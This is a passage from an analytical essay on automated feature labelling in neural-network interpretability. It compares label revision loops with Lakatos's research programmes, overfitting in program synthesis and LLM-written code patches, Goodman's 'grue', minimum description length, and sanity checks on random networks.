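Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected to this tolerance in the same 1970 volume. He argued that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that appears to be degenerating may be about to recover. But for any time limit, we can ask why we shouldn't wait a little longer. In *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, Maxwell (2005) similarly complains that Lakatos's method yields verdicts only long after the event.

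Lakatos answered that a programme is eliminated by a better rival, not by a deadline. The rival must explain the old programme's successes and also predict new facts. This does not fully meet the objection, since Lakatos admits that a defeated programme can come back. He later added that people may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about how badly it is doing. This is sensible advice, but it includes no criterion for when to abandon the programme.

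The objection is much weaker for labels than for theories in physics. Physicists waited 26 years for the neutrino to be detected, whereas measuring a feature's activation on "isn't" takes seconds. Lakatos says that experiments often settle the choice between successive versions of a theory within one programme quite easily. A research team can therefore set a deadline without much risk, for example by replacing revision A with revision B if B does better on the next 20 contractions. If this turns out to be a mistake, the team can restore the old label from the log.

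### One label, a series of labels or the whole practice

Lakatos insisted that only a series of theories can be progressive or degenerating, and that calling a single theory "scientific" is a category mistake. For example, the label "can't" can be progressive as a revision of "n't". If an explaining model had proposed "can't" first, the label would be just as accurate, but it would be neither progressive nor degenerating, because there would be no earlier label to improve on and no failure to avoid.

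A label's history is more useful to someone running a revision loop than to someone looking up a feature in Neuronpedia, who mainly needs to know how accurate the label is and can use its history only as a clue. Suppose the label goes from "n't" to "n't, except won't and don't", and then needs further exceptions for "isn't" and "hasn't". Each version fits every example known when it was written, but each earlier version failed on new contractions. These repeated failures are a good reason to abandon "n't" and try "can't".

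Lakatos might have objected to applying his test to labels. He thought isolated generalisations such as "all swans are white" were poor examples of science, and he dismissed research that consisted of patched-up trial and error. A revision loop that works on one feature at a time looks much like such research. His first three conditions still distinguish revision A from revision B, but the fourth requires a programme that gives the labels a common plan.

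*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) applies Lakatos's ideas to assess the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In their account, the programme's core is the idea that such networks are a good language for stating testable theories of how the brain computes. The belt contains the choices researchers can change, such as a network's architecture, training data and learning rule.

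One example from Doerig and colleagues is that tiny changes to an image can fool a network without fooling a person. They conclude that current networks lack some mechanism that people have, and that finding it will improve future models. A critic might conclude instead that networks are false models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues judge the research programme "highly progressive".

Scientists who work in the field made that judgement, and their interpretation of the failures calls for caution. Any failure can be attributed to a missing mechanism, so doing so counts as progress only if someone finds the mechanism and it predicts something other than that failure. Still, these scientists set a demanding standard, since they describe degenerating programmes as ones that often keep confirming very similar ideas.

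For feature labelling, a plausible core is that a network's activations break down into features whose meanings people can state. The belt would then include the type of SAE, its size, the labels and the tests. But the choice of core is partly arbitrary. Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, notes that it is difficult to reconstruct a programme's core without clear rules for doing so. A weaker core would be only that the activations break down into features, which could hold even if many of them had no short description. Doerig and colleagues make a related point about the brain, where neurons may respond to complex properties that match human categories only imperfectly.

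The explanation of polysemantic neurons supports calling the programme progressive. The idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons explained why these neurons exist, and also suggested that a sparse decomposition would reveal features with clearer meanings. SAEs have partly confirmed this. Absorption is another good example, because it explains why a general feature misses some texts and also predicts that a more specific feature will be active on them.

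Lakatos describes a similar success in chemistry. In 1815, William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades trying to improve purification methods. They were roughly right, because natural chlorine is a mixture of about three quarters atoms of weight 35 and one quarter atoms of weight 37. SAEs are a purification method of a kind, and a feature with two meanings may be a mixture that a better method would separate.

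The objection is that researchers can excuse any failure by saying "the features are not pure enough yet." For example, after none of the 248 candidate reasoning features survived testing, researchers can reply that reasoning is spread across many features. This could well be true, but so far it only removes the conflict with the evidence. To make the revision progressive, they would have to name a particular group of features and predict that its combined activity will persist under paraphrases that keep the reasoning and disappear on text that only sounds like reasoning.

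## Overfitting in program synthesis and program repair

Labels that gain an exception after every failure have a close counterpart in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a statement of what they should do. Many synthesis tools also propose a program, receive a counterexample and try again. Overfitting is easier to study in program synthesis than in feature labels, because researchers often know exactly what counts as a correct program.

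### How counterexample-guided synthesis works

The standard method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples it has so far. A verifier then checks the program against a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and either proves that the program is right for every possible input or returns an input on which it is wrong. The learner adds that input and its correct output to the examples, then proposes another program.

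Suppose the program should return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y, and the learner may use only x, y, comparisons and "if".

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 1 |
| 3 | if x ≥ y then x, otherwise y | none | |

Now suppose the learner may also use arithmetic. After round 2 it could propose x + y, which gives 1 on both examples. The verifier would reject this with x = 1, y = 1, where the sum is 2. The learner could then propose x + y − xy, which fits all three examples but gives 0 when both numbers are 2. Both candidates are spurious, meaning they fit every example seen when proposed but violate the specification. The learner could not have proposed either one without arithmetic.

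### Richer grammars and spurious candidates

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of letting a learner use a wider range of expressions. They ran five leading synthesis tools on 180 problems, with a 30-minute limit per run. Every problem asked for a loop invariant, a statement about a program's variables that stays true each time the program repeats a loop and is strong enough to prove that the program works.

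They repeated the runs with six grammars, each a set of expressions that a tool may use. The most limited grammar allowed only statements that quantities were equal or unequal. The others added, in turn, order comparisons, addition and subtraction, multiplication by a constant, multiplication of variables, and arbitrary integer arithmetic.

Some problems were solvable only with the richer grammars. But every tool began to fail on problems it had solved with a poorer grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammars grew. For example, adding multiplication by a constant to the grammar made the tool CVC4 fail on 21 problems that it could otherwise solve.

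A richer grammar can slow a tool down by giving it more expressions to search and by producing more spurious candidates, each of which requires another round. To separate these effects, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds used by one tool, LoopInvGen, and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Among those slower runs, the number of rounds rose in 27%, stayed the same in 67% and fell in 6%.

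The larger search space therefore explains most of the slowdowns, and overfitting contributes to a sizeable minority of them. But the comparison leaves out failed runs, so it would miss any in which the tool kept trying spurious candidates until it timed out.

On one problem, a short loop that counts upwards, LoopInvGen needed more rounds as its grammar grew, which clearly shows the effect of overfitting.

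| What the grammar adds | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Equality only | not solved | |
| Order comparisons | 19 | 0.32 |
| Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 |
| Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| Any integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

With the richest grammar, the intermediate candidates included conditions such as x²y > 1 and (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which have no obvious connection to counting upwards. LoopInvGen took 31 more rounds to find the same invariant it had found with multiplication by a constant.

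### What the theorems say, and whether they apply to labels

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of spurious candidates. For a problem S, a grammar E and a set of examples Z,

Ω(S, Z) = the number of expressions in E that fit every example in Z but do not solve S.

Ω is the number of spurious candidates in a grammar, so if Ω is zero, any candidate that fits the examples is correct. Enlarging the grammar can never reduce Ω, because all the old spurious candidates are still in it. Ω does not measure how likely a learner is to choose a spurious candidate.

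They also prove "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that with an expressive enough grammar, no learner can solve every problem from a limited number of counterexamples. Suppose there are |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, and the grammar can express k different functions. Choose a number of counterexamples m that is smaller than |X|. If

k > Σ |X|! |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!, summed from i = 0 to m,

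then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m counterexamples, although a different learner could.

The proof works by counting. The right-hand side is the number of sequences of up to m counterexamples. A learner that always responds to the same sequence in the same way can reach only one function per sequence, so if the grammar has more functions than there are sequences, the learner cannot reach some of them. For example, with ten texts and a yes-or-no answer for each, there are 1 + 20 + 360 = 381 sequences of up to two counterexamples. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer yes or no for the ten texts, so the learner cannot reach at least 643 of them.

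This theorem does not apply to feature labels, even though English is far more expressive than any of the six grammars. It requires a grammar that is large compared with the number of inputs. There are far fewer labels of up to 50 tokens than texts of 64 tokens, so the condition fails even for a single counterexample. A second theorem covers infinitely many inputs, but it requires uncountably many functions, which is more than even an endless numbered list could hold. Finite English sentences can be listed that way, so this theorem does not apply either.

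The result about Ω does apply here. A loop that is allowed to add exceptions such as "except banjos" has at least as many spurious labels available as one that isn't. Experiments are needed to determine whether it selects them.

To reduce overfitting, Padhi and colleagues run several copies of a tool at once, each with a different grammar, and take the first solution that any copy finds. With this method, failures tended to decrease as the grammars grew. They also built a faster version that combines the grammars in a single search and tries the less expressive sets of expressions first. On problems from a 2018 competition, it solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning version of LoopInvGen solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

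A labelling loop could similarly try labels with no exceptions before labels with one exception. But Padhi and colleagues' method depends on a verifier to recognise when one of the simpler searches has found a correct answer.

### Whether better counterexamples help

CEGIS depends on how the verifier chooses counterexamples as well as on the learner's language. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) asked whether more helpful counterexamples would let CEGIS learn more. CEGIS is certain to find the correct program if the number of candidates is finite, but the search may never end if it is infinite.

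One kind of helpful verifier always returns the smallest counterexample. Suppose the target is the square from −1 to 1 in each direction on a grid of whole numbers, and the learner's first guess is the whole grid. If "smallest" means closest to the centre, the verifier could return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which mark the four sides of the square.

Jha and Seshia prove that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample does not let a learner identify anything it could not eventually identify with an ordinary verifier. The learner can find the smallest counterexample itself by asking the ordinary verifier about one point at a time, in order of size. The proof ignores how long identification takes, so well-chosen counterexamples may still be very valuable to a revision loop that has only three rounds.

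Another kind of verifier returns only counterexamples that are smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen. This changes what a learner can identify, helping in some cases and hurting in others. Suppose the target is "numbers below 10" and the learner guesses "numbers below 20". All the counterexamples, from 10 to 19, are larger than all the correct examples, so the verifier never returns one. In other problems the restriction helps, because the verifier's replies give a learner with limited memory information about earlier examples that it has not kept.

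Ma and colleagues' close negatives, which resemble known active texts, restrict the search in a similar way. A search that used only these negatives could miss a whole subject that the label wrongly includes, if that subject is unlike any known active text.

Jha and Seshia's verifiers also report only what a candidate wrongly includes. The learner uses a separate supply of correct examples, which eventually covers everything in the target, to find what the candidate omits. Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, has no such supply beyond its first ten active texts.

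### Patches that pass the tests

Program repair is a closer parallel to feature labelling, because it usually has no verifier. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, and searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes the program pass every test. Each test checks only one case, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), studied overfitting in program repair using homework from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one used to guide the repair and the other to judge the result. The median patch from GenProg, an early repair tool, passed all the guiding tests but only 75% of the others. Patches were better when the guiding tests covered more of the program's behaviour. Removing unnecessary changes from the patches did not reduce overfitting.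 The students overfitted to their tests too, so the problem is not specific to automated tools.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches available for 69 bugs in large, widely used programs. For 45 of the bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch, and for most of the others there was at most one. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones. They were only tens of times more common for the programming language PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as the other programs.

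Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, yet the tools often found correct patches for fewer, because testing took longer and a wrong patch that passed the tests was more likely to come up before the correct one. The second reason resembles Padhi and colleagues' finding, but the consequence is worse without a verifier, because the tool may return a spurious candidate as the answer instead of rejecting it and going one more round.

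Some repair tools infer general constraints on the code from the tests. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *Automatic Programming* as a way to reduce overfitting, but Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found that tools of this kind still overfit in various ways.

### Patches written by language models

Language models encode far more information about ordinary code than GenProg did, but their patches can also overfit the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three tools built on language models had written for a benchmark of real software problems. All of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 7.8% failed the projects' full test suites. By generating further tests, the researchers also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the human developers' fix. Because a patch can behave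 differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect.

One of their examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With a setting called "evaluate" turned off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". SymPy checked each coordinate with a function that finds the imaginary part of a number, and when the setting was off, it always treated the function's output as a sign that there was one. The developers' fix checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The generated patch skips the check whenever the setting is off, which stops the false alarm but also makes SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates.

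The patch is an ad hoc revision in code. Like the label "n't, except won't and don't", it makes exceptions for the cases that failed and leaves the faulty rule in place everywhere else.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tested a procedure very close to a revision loop. A language model wrote a patch for each of 449 problems, and the same model wrote a test from the problem's description. If the patch failed the test, the loop revised the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the loop had not used.

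With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the original patches passed the model's own test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The loop then worked on the other 220 problems and produced 22 more patches that passed the model's test, but 14 of them (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. The combined failure rate rose to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the combined rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

These figures show that passing the tests was much weaker evidence of a correct patch after revision than before it, but they do not prove that revision caused the higher failure rate. The loop received only problems on which the first attempt had failed, which were probably harder than the rest, and some of the model's tests may have been wrong. The net gain from revision was also smaller than it appeared, at five problems. Eight of Claude's 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those problems was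 already solved before revision, and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct.

Both models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5, on 832 bugs in Java programs. Depending on the model and the task, between 21.0% and 55.9% of patches passed the developers' tests. The researchers also inspected 812 repairs and found that 72.7% were faulty, including some that had passed every test. In 45.9% of the faulty repairs, the model had misidentified the cause of the bug, so many of these failures began before the model wrote a patch that could overfit the tests.

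Cai and colleagues also warn that a model can write a wrong patch and a test that the patch passes. Both may rest on the same misunderstanding, so the passing result is weak evidence that either is right. SAGE has the same risk because it uses GPT-5 for all four of its roles.

### The argument from expressiveness

These results suggest an argument that revision loops for feature labels will tend to produce lists of exceptions:

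1. Natural language can state any exception.
2. The search for counterexamples returns a finite number of cases.
3. The loop rewards the model that revises the label for fitting those cases.
4. Nothing in the score penalises a complicated label.
5. So we should expect many revisions to be patches that fit the known cases and do not generalise.

The first premise is nearly true. A 50-token label is too short to list hundreds of exceptions, but it can easily fit the handful that a short loop will find. SAGE's label that excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster" shows that loops sometimes produce such lists.

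Someone could reply that language models favour familiar concepts. A model is more likely to propose "stringed instruments" than "violins, harps and the third verse of a particular song", even though English can express both. Research on program repair gives this reply some support. Long and Rinard compared two tools on 19 bugs for which a correct patch was available. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 bugs when the tool had learned from successful human patches, compared with 11 when it ranked patches by hand-written rules.

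A preference for the familiar therefore helps only if the right answer is familiar. "Negative contractions" is a more familiar concept than "can't but no other contraction", but it was the wrong label for that feature. The SymPy patch was familiar too, since programmers often skip a check under some condition.

The second premise is true of every loop, but on its own it proves little. LoopInvGen found a correct invariant after 88 counterexamples or fewer. The outcome depends on whether there are enough tests for the number of labels that the language allows. Suppose the language allows 1,000 wrong labels that each agree with the feature on 80% of texts. If the tests are independent, about 69 of these labels will survive 12 tests (0.8¹² ≈ 0.069), and only about one will survive 31 tests.

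If the loop may add one exception, chosen from 1,000 possible words, there are up to a thousand times as many labels, and it takes about 31 more tests to bring the number of surviving labels back down to one. Yet a loop will often add an exception after a single failed test. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that more varied tests reduce overfitting.

The third premise holds for SAGE, which can write an exception for a specific failure, but not for NeuronScope, which gives its model only scores, or for *SAEExplainer*, which does not revise its labels.

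Hiding the failures does not fully prevent overfitting. In one version of their experiment, Ahmed and colleagues told the model only whether its patch had passed and gave it no other hints. Of the revised patches that then passed the visible test, 8 out of 14 from Claude and 11 out of 16 from GPT-4o still failed the hidden tests. These numbers are too small to tell whether hiding the test made any difference, but they show that a model can overfit to a test without seeing it.

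The fourth premise is true of the standard scores, none of which penalizes length. Length may still be penalized indirectly, since a judge model can misapply a long, awkward label, and many systems prompt for a short one. But brevity is not enough to prevent overfitting, as the trimmed GenProg patches showed, and a label's complexity is hard to measure.

Most loops stop after a few rounds, which limits how many exceptions a label can have but does not make any of them more likely to generalise. The SymPy patch, for example, needed only one condition. Stopping early can also make things worse if a loop accepts the first label that passes, because a spurious label may come up before the correct one.

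The argument therefore shows only that loops that receive their failures as feedback, run few tests and stop at the first success will probably add some ad hoc exceptions, not how many they will add. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe InterpAgent as keeping an explicit record of its hypotheses and tests. Researchers could use such records to count how many revisions only added an exception, and how often those exceptions were still correct on new texts.

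### The missing verifier

The most important difference between CEGIS and a revision loop is how they end. CEGIS succeeds only when a verifier proves that the candidate is correct, so overfitting can slow it down or keep it from finding an answer, but it cannot return a spurious program. A revision loop checks labels only against samples, so it can stop at a spurious label.

A verifier for labels would be very hard to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰⁰ possible texts of 64 tokens, far too many to test one by one. Program verifiers avoid this problem by reasoning about all inputs at once, but they need an exact specification. The label "stringed instruments" has no definition exact enough to decide whether it applies to every possible text, including texts about toy ukuleles or a guitar turned into a lamp.

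Padhi and colleagues note that their idea of overfitting does not apply to synthesis tools whose specification is just a set of examples, because any program that fits the examples counts as correct. A revision loop could also rule out overfitting by definition, by treating its test texts as all that the label has to describe, but people who look up a label want it to hold for other texts too.

Testing a label on random samples can still limit how wrong it is likely to be. A label that is wrong on 22% of texts would pass 12 random tests about 5% of the time, so 12 passes don't rule out a high error rate. With 300 random tests, a label would have the same 5% chance of passing if it were wrong on about 1% of texts. Both calculations assume that the test texts are typical of those that matter and that the loop did not use them to write the label.

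Feature labelling also has an advantage over program repair. A new test for a program needs a correct expected output, which the models that Cai and colleagues studied sometimes got wrong. To test a feature label, researchers can run the network and measure the feature's activation, although the judge may still misread the label.

This advantage affects which questions researchers can answer. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, studies comparisons between repair tools when nobody knows whether some of the patches are correct. If two tools each propose a patch for the same bug and both patches pass every available test, further tests might show that one or both are wrong. But they can never show that either is right, so they cannot establish that one tool has won. In one such comparison, 34.7 hours of computing on further tests left the result undecided, while re-running the developers' fix,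 which was known to be correct, settled it in 0.8 hours.

Likewise, no number of passed tests can prove that a label is right about every text. But measuring the activation on a text shows whether the label is right about that text, so researchers can compare two labels by how often each is right on new texts.

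## Telling a gerrymandered description from a complicated truth

A revision loop often ends with one strange label and no obvious alternative to compare it with. SAGE's label for one feature covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster". For another feature, InterpAgent proposed "Pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology". Each label could be a series of patches or an accurate description of an odd feature.

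### Two odd labels

Spelling explains much of SAGE's case. The three words that activate the feature all contain "mst" followed by "a" or "r", while "Amsterdam" and "hamster" have an "e" there. SAGE's label, which Han and colleagues report as beginning "Specific -mstr/-msta lexemes", nearly states this rule, but the word "specific" restricts it to a list of three words. Without that word, the label would predict activity on "filmstrip".

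The feature is inactive on the plural "hamstrings", which is a counterexample to the spelling rule, so a rule about tokens might do better. Suppose the tokenizer splits the words that activate the feature as Darm|stadt, ham|string and Arm|strong, keeps "Amsterdam" and "hamster" whole, and splits the plural as hamstr|ings. (These splits are invented.) The feature might then respond to a token that starts with "st" directly after one that ends in "m". If the tokenizer also splits film|strip and gem|stone, testing those two words is enough to choose between the three descriptions.

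| Word | SAGE's result | List of three words | "mst" before "a" or "r" | Token ending in "m", then one starting with "st" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt, hamstring, Armstrong | active | active | active | active |
| Amsterdam, hamster | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| hamstrings | silent | silent | active | silent |
| filmstrip | not reported | silent | active | active |
| gemstone | not reported | silent | silent | active |

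Neither rule covers "amnesty", the feature's other accepted explanation. But SAGE's label excludes the name "Amnesty International", which also suggests that tokenization matters, because a capital letter can change how a tokenizer splits a word. The list is therefore probably accurate for the words SAGE tried, and a single rule may explain most of it.

InterpAgent's label looks more like a patch. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando rank five labels for the feature by their average position on the seven scores. "Coding snippets and equations" came first, the original label about medical research came second, and the label with Spanish morphology came fourth. An earlier revision had paired the same subjects, pharmacology and geometry, with "compound or hyphenated scientific forms". The loop kept this odd pair and changed only the qualification.

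The word "with" also makes the label ambiguous. It could mean that the feature needs both a technical subject and Spanish, or that Spanish word endings activate it on their own. Four texts would help settle this: a passage about drugs and a recipe, each in Spanish and in English. If the feature needs both, only the Spanish passage about drugs will activate it. If Spanish is a separate trigger, the Spanish recipe will activate it too. If the Spanish clause came from an accident in the test prompts, both passages about drugs will activate it and neither recipe will.

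### Goodman's "grue"

A gerrymandered electoral district has a boundary drawn around the homes of known voters. Similarly, a gerrymandered description has a boundary that follows the cases already seen rather than a single property or mechanism. The standard philosophical example comes from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction," published in 1955.

Goodman invented the word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines as green before a time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after t. Goodman called predicates such as "green" projectible, meaning that we can reasonably extend them to new cases, and asked what makes "grue" different.

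Goodman argued that what counts as simple depends on the language, so "grue" can't be ruled out as more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts his argument. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, would have to define "green" as grue before t or bleen after it, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

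We can do the same with feature labels. Let a "strute" be a stringed instrument in any text that the loop has tested and a flute in any other text. If "stringed instruments" fits all the results so far, "strutes" fits them too. A language model is unlikely to propose "strutes", but "stringed instruments, except in the sentence 'She tuned the banjo'" has a similar flaw, because its boundary depends on which sentence the loop happened to try.

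*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* expresses doubt that an analysis of language alone can solve Goodman's new riddle of induction. If we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect our predictions to fail, so the difference between "green" and "grue" is partly a fact about the world. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that a real solution has to cover more than the "grue" example and should also explain what distinguishes the models that scientists regard as the state of the art.

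### If the network's categories are not ours

A feature label describes a network, whose categories need not match ours. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that networks seem to develop reliable concepts, even if they do not store them in single units. It also suggests that human concepts may be social conventions rather than natural kinds (groupings that exist whether or not anyone names them). A rule about adjacent tokens looks arbitrary to a person but may be natural for a network, since tokens are its only input. An early layer may also treat "cello" and "banjo" as unrelated, although we group them as stringed instruments.

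If this is right, a label's familiarity is not evidence of whether it is true or gerrymandered. It would be fairer to judge labels by the predicates available to the network, such as tokens, their positions and the features of earlier layers.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* argues that explanations based on features people cannot perceive are unlikely to give anyone a feeling of understanding. Someone auditing a model may get little from a label based on such features, even if it is accurate.

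The objection is also too easy to use, because anyone can defend a patched label by saying that the network's concepts differ from ours. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets a demanding standard for claims about human concepts. Single units must be active together with the concept, and removing those units must destroy the concept's role in the network's predictions. Claims about alien concepts should meet a comparable standard. A defender of the "Darmstadt" list, for example, should be able to name the tokens or earlier features that mark its boundary.

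### Description length as a test

We can measure complexity by counting the bits needed to write a label and then correct its errors. Under the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best label is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, and each word in a label takes 10 bits, enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. To correct an error, the researcher has to specify which of the 1,000 texts the label is wrong about, which takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A clause of eight words takes 80 bits, so adding it reduces the total length of the label and corrections only if it removes more than eight errors.

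| Label | Bits for the words | Errors left | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringed instruments | 20 | 12 | 120 | 140 |
| Stringed instruments, except in the sentence "She tuned the banjo" | 100 | 11 | 110 | 210 |
| Stringed instruments, but only in passages about classical concert music | 100 | 2 | 20 | 120 |

Both clauses have eight words. The clause about concert music removes ten errors and lowers the total, while the clause about a single sentence raises the total by 70 bits.

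Whether an exception is worth adding depends on the sample. "Except banjos" takes 20 bits, so it saves bits overall if the 1,000 texts include three banjos, but not if they include one. In a million texts with one banjo per thousand, naming each error takes about 20 bits and the exception removes 1,000 errors, so it saves far more bits than it uses. A real exception therefore saves bits in a large enough sample, however rare it is. The clause about one sentence still does not if that sentence occurs only once. A loop can distort this calculation by writing many banjo sentences after the first failure, so the sample should resemble the text people want the label to describe.

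The result also depends on how the errors are encoded. The table counts 10 bits for each error, but the order of the errors doesn't matter. If the order isn't encoded, identifying 12 texts out of 1,000 takes about 91 bits, and identifying two takes about 19. The clause about concert music then saves 72 bits but takes 80 to state, so it now fails.

Goodman's reply to the appeal to simplicity also applies here. A language with one word for "stringed instruments in classical concert music" would encode the whole label in 10 bits. In principle, the choice of language matters less as the sample grows, because a dictionary between two languages has a fixed length. But the dictionary may be much longer than a ten-word label, and a revision loop may have only a few dozen test results. Description length works well for rejecting a long clause that covers a single text, but it is unreliable in close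 cases.

### Longer formulas for neurons in vision networks

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons in vision networks with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and used a search that was free to lengthen them. The formulas were built from 1,105 concepts that people had marked in a set of images. A neuron counted as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5%. A formula's score was the area where the neuron was active and the formula applied, divided by the area where at least one of these was true, so a perfect match scored 1.

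Longer formulas fitted better. Across the 512 neurons of an image classifier's last convolutional layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and gained little after that. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-part formula that listed pitches, courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The longer formula was useful here because it showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. But with an average score of 0.099, even the longer formulas leave most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

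Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. In 28 of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection but the images did. One neuron detects vertical rails, a concept that nobody had marked in the images, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". SAGE's list of three words may likewise be a simple rule written in a vocabulary that lacks the right term.

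A less informative description can also get a better score. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn that lengthening a formula can inflate its score. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found a three-concept formula for each range. The average score was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest, but 93% of the formulas in the weakest range were what they call default labels, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same method gives such labels to untrained networks.

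Chance explains much of this. If two unrelated regions each cover half of every image, they will overlap on a quarter of it and together cover three quarters, which gives a score of 0.33. If each covers only 0.5%, the expected score is about 0.0025. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, so a high score for them is weak evidence of what the neuron detects.

The searches can also miss the best-scoring formula. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best partial formulas at each step, a method called beam search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the best-scoring formula of a given length. In three networks, beam search had found a different formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons. The differences in score were small. In the first network, for instance, these neurons averaged 0.073 with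 beam search and 0.077 with the new algorithm.

Explanations with similar or identical scores can still differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the new algorithm found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Their scores are identical because the two formulas disagree only about ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has no such image. La Rosa and Gilpin regard the new formula as correct, since the old one excludes a case that nobody has checked. But the new formula predicts activity in the same unchecked case. To choose between them, someone would have to paste a ball pit into a picture of a dining room and see whether the neuron activates.

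### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

La Rosa and colleagues got their default labels by testing their method where there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such controls should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found signals in its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions.

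In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAE labels. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had another model label and score 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, though fuzzing separated them better in the smallest models. Detection gave similar results in the smaller models they report, and measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations often failed to separate the networks too.

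Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained network from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, as features became more abstract. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few, and the spread did not grow in the same way.

This suggests that many labels for random networks are true. A random network still processes the token "banjo" consistently, so a feature can respond to that token. If one does, the label "banjo" is accurate and its high score is correct. The control shows that a high score is weak evidence of learned computation, but not that the label is gerrymandered.

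Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on three tests:

- **Label accuracy:** 0.88 against 0.90, for one type of SAE.
- **Predicting a concept such as sentiment from a single feature:** 0.69 against 0.72.
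- **Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others:** 0.73 against 0.72.

The label test used 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones, so it probably contained few near misses.

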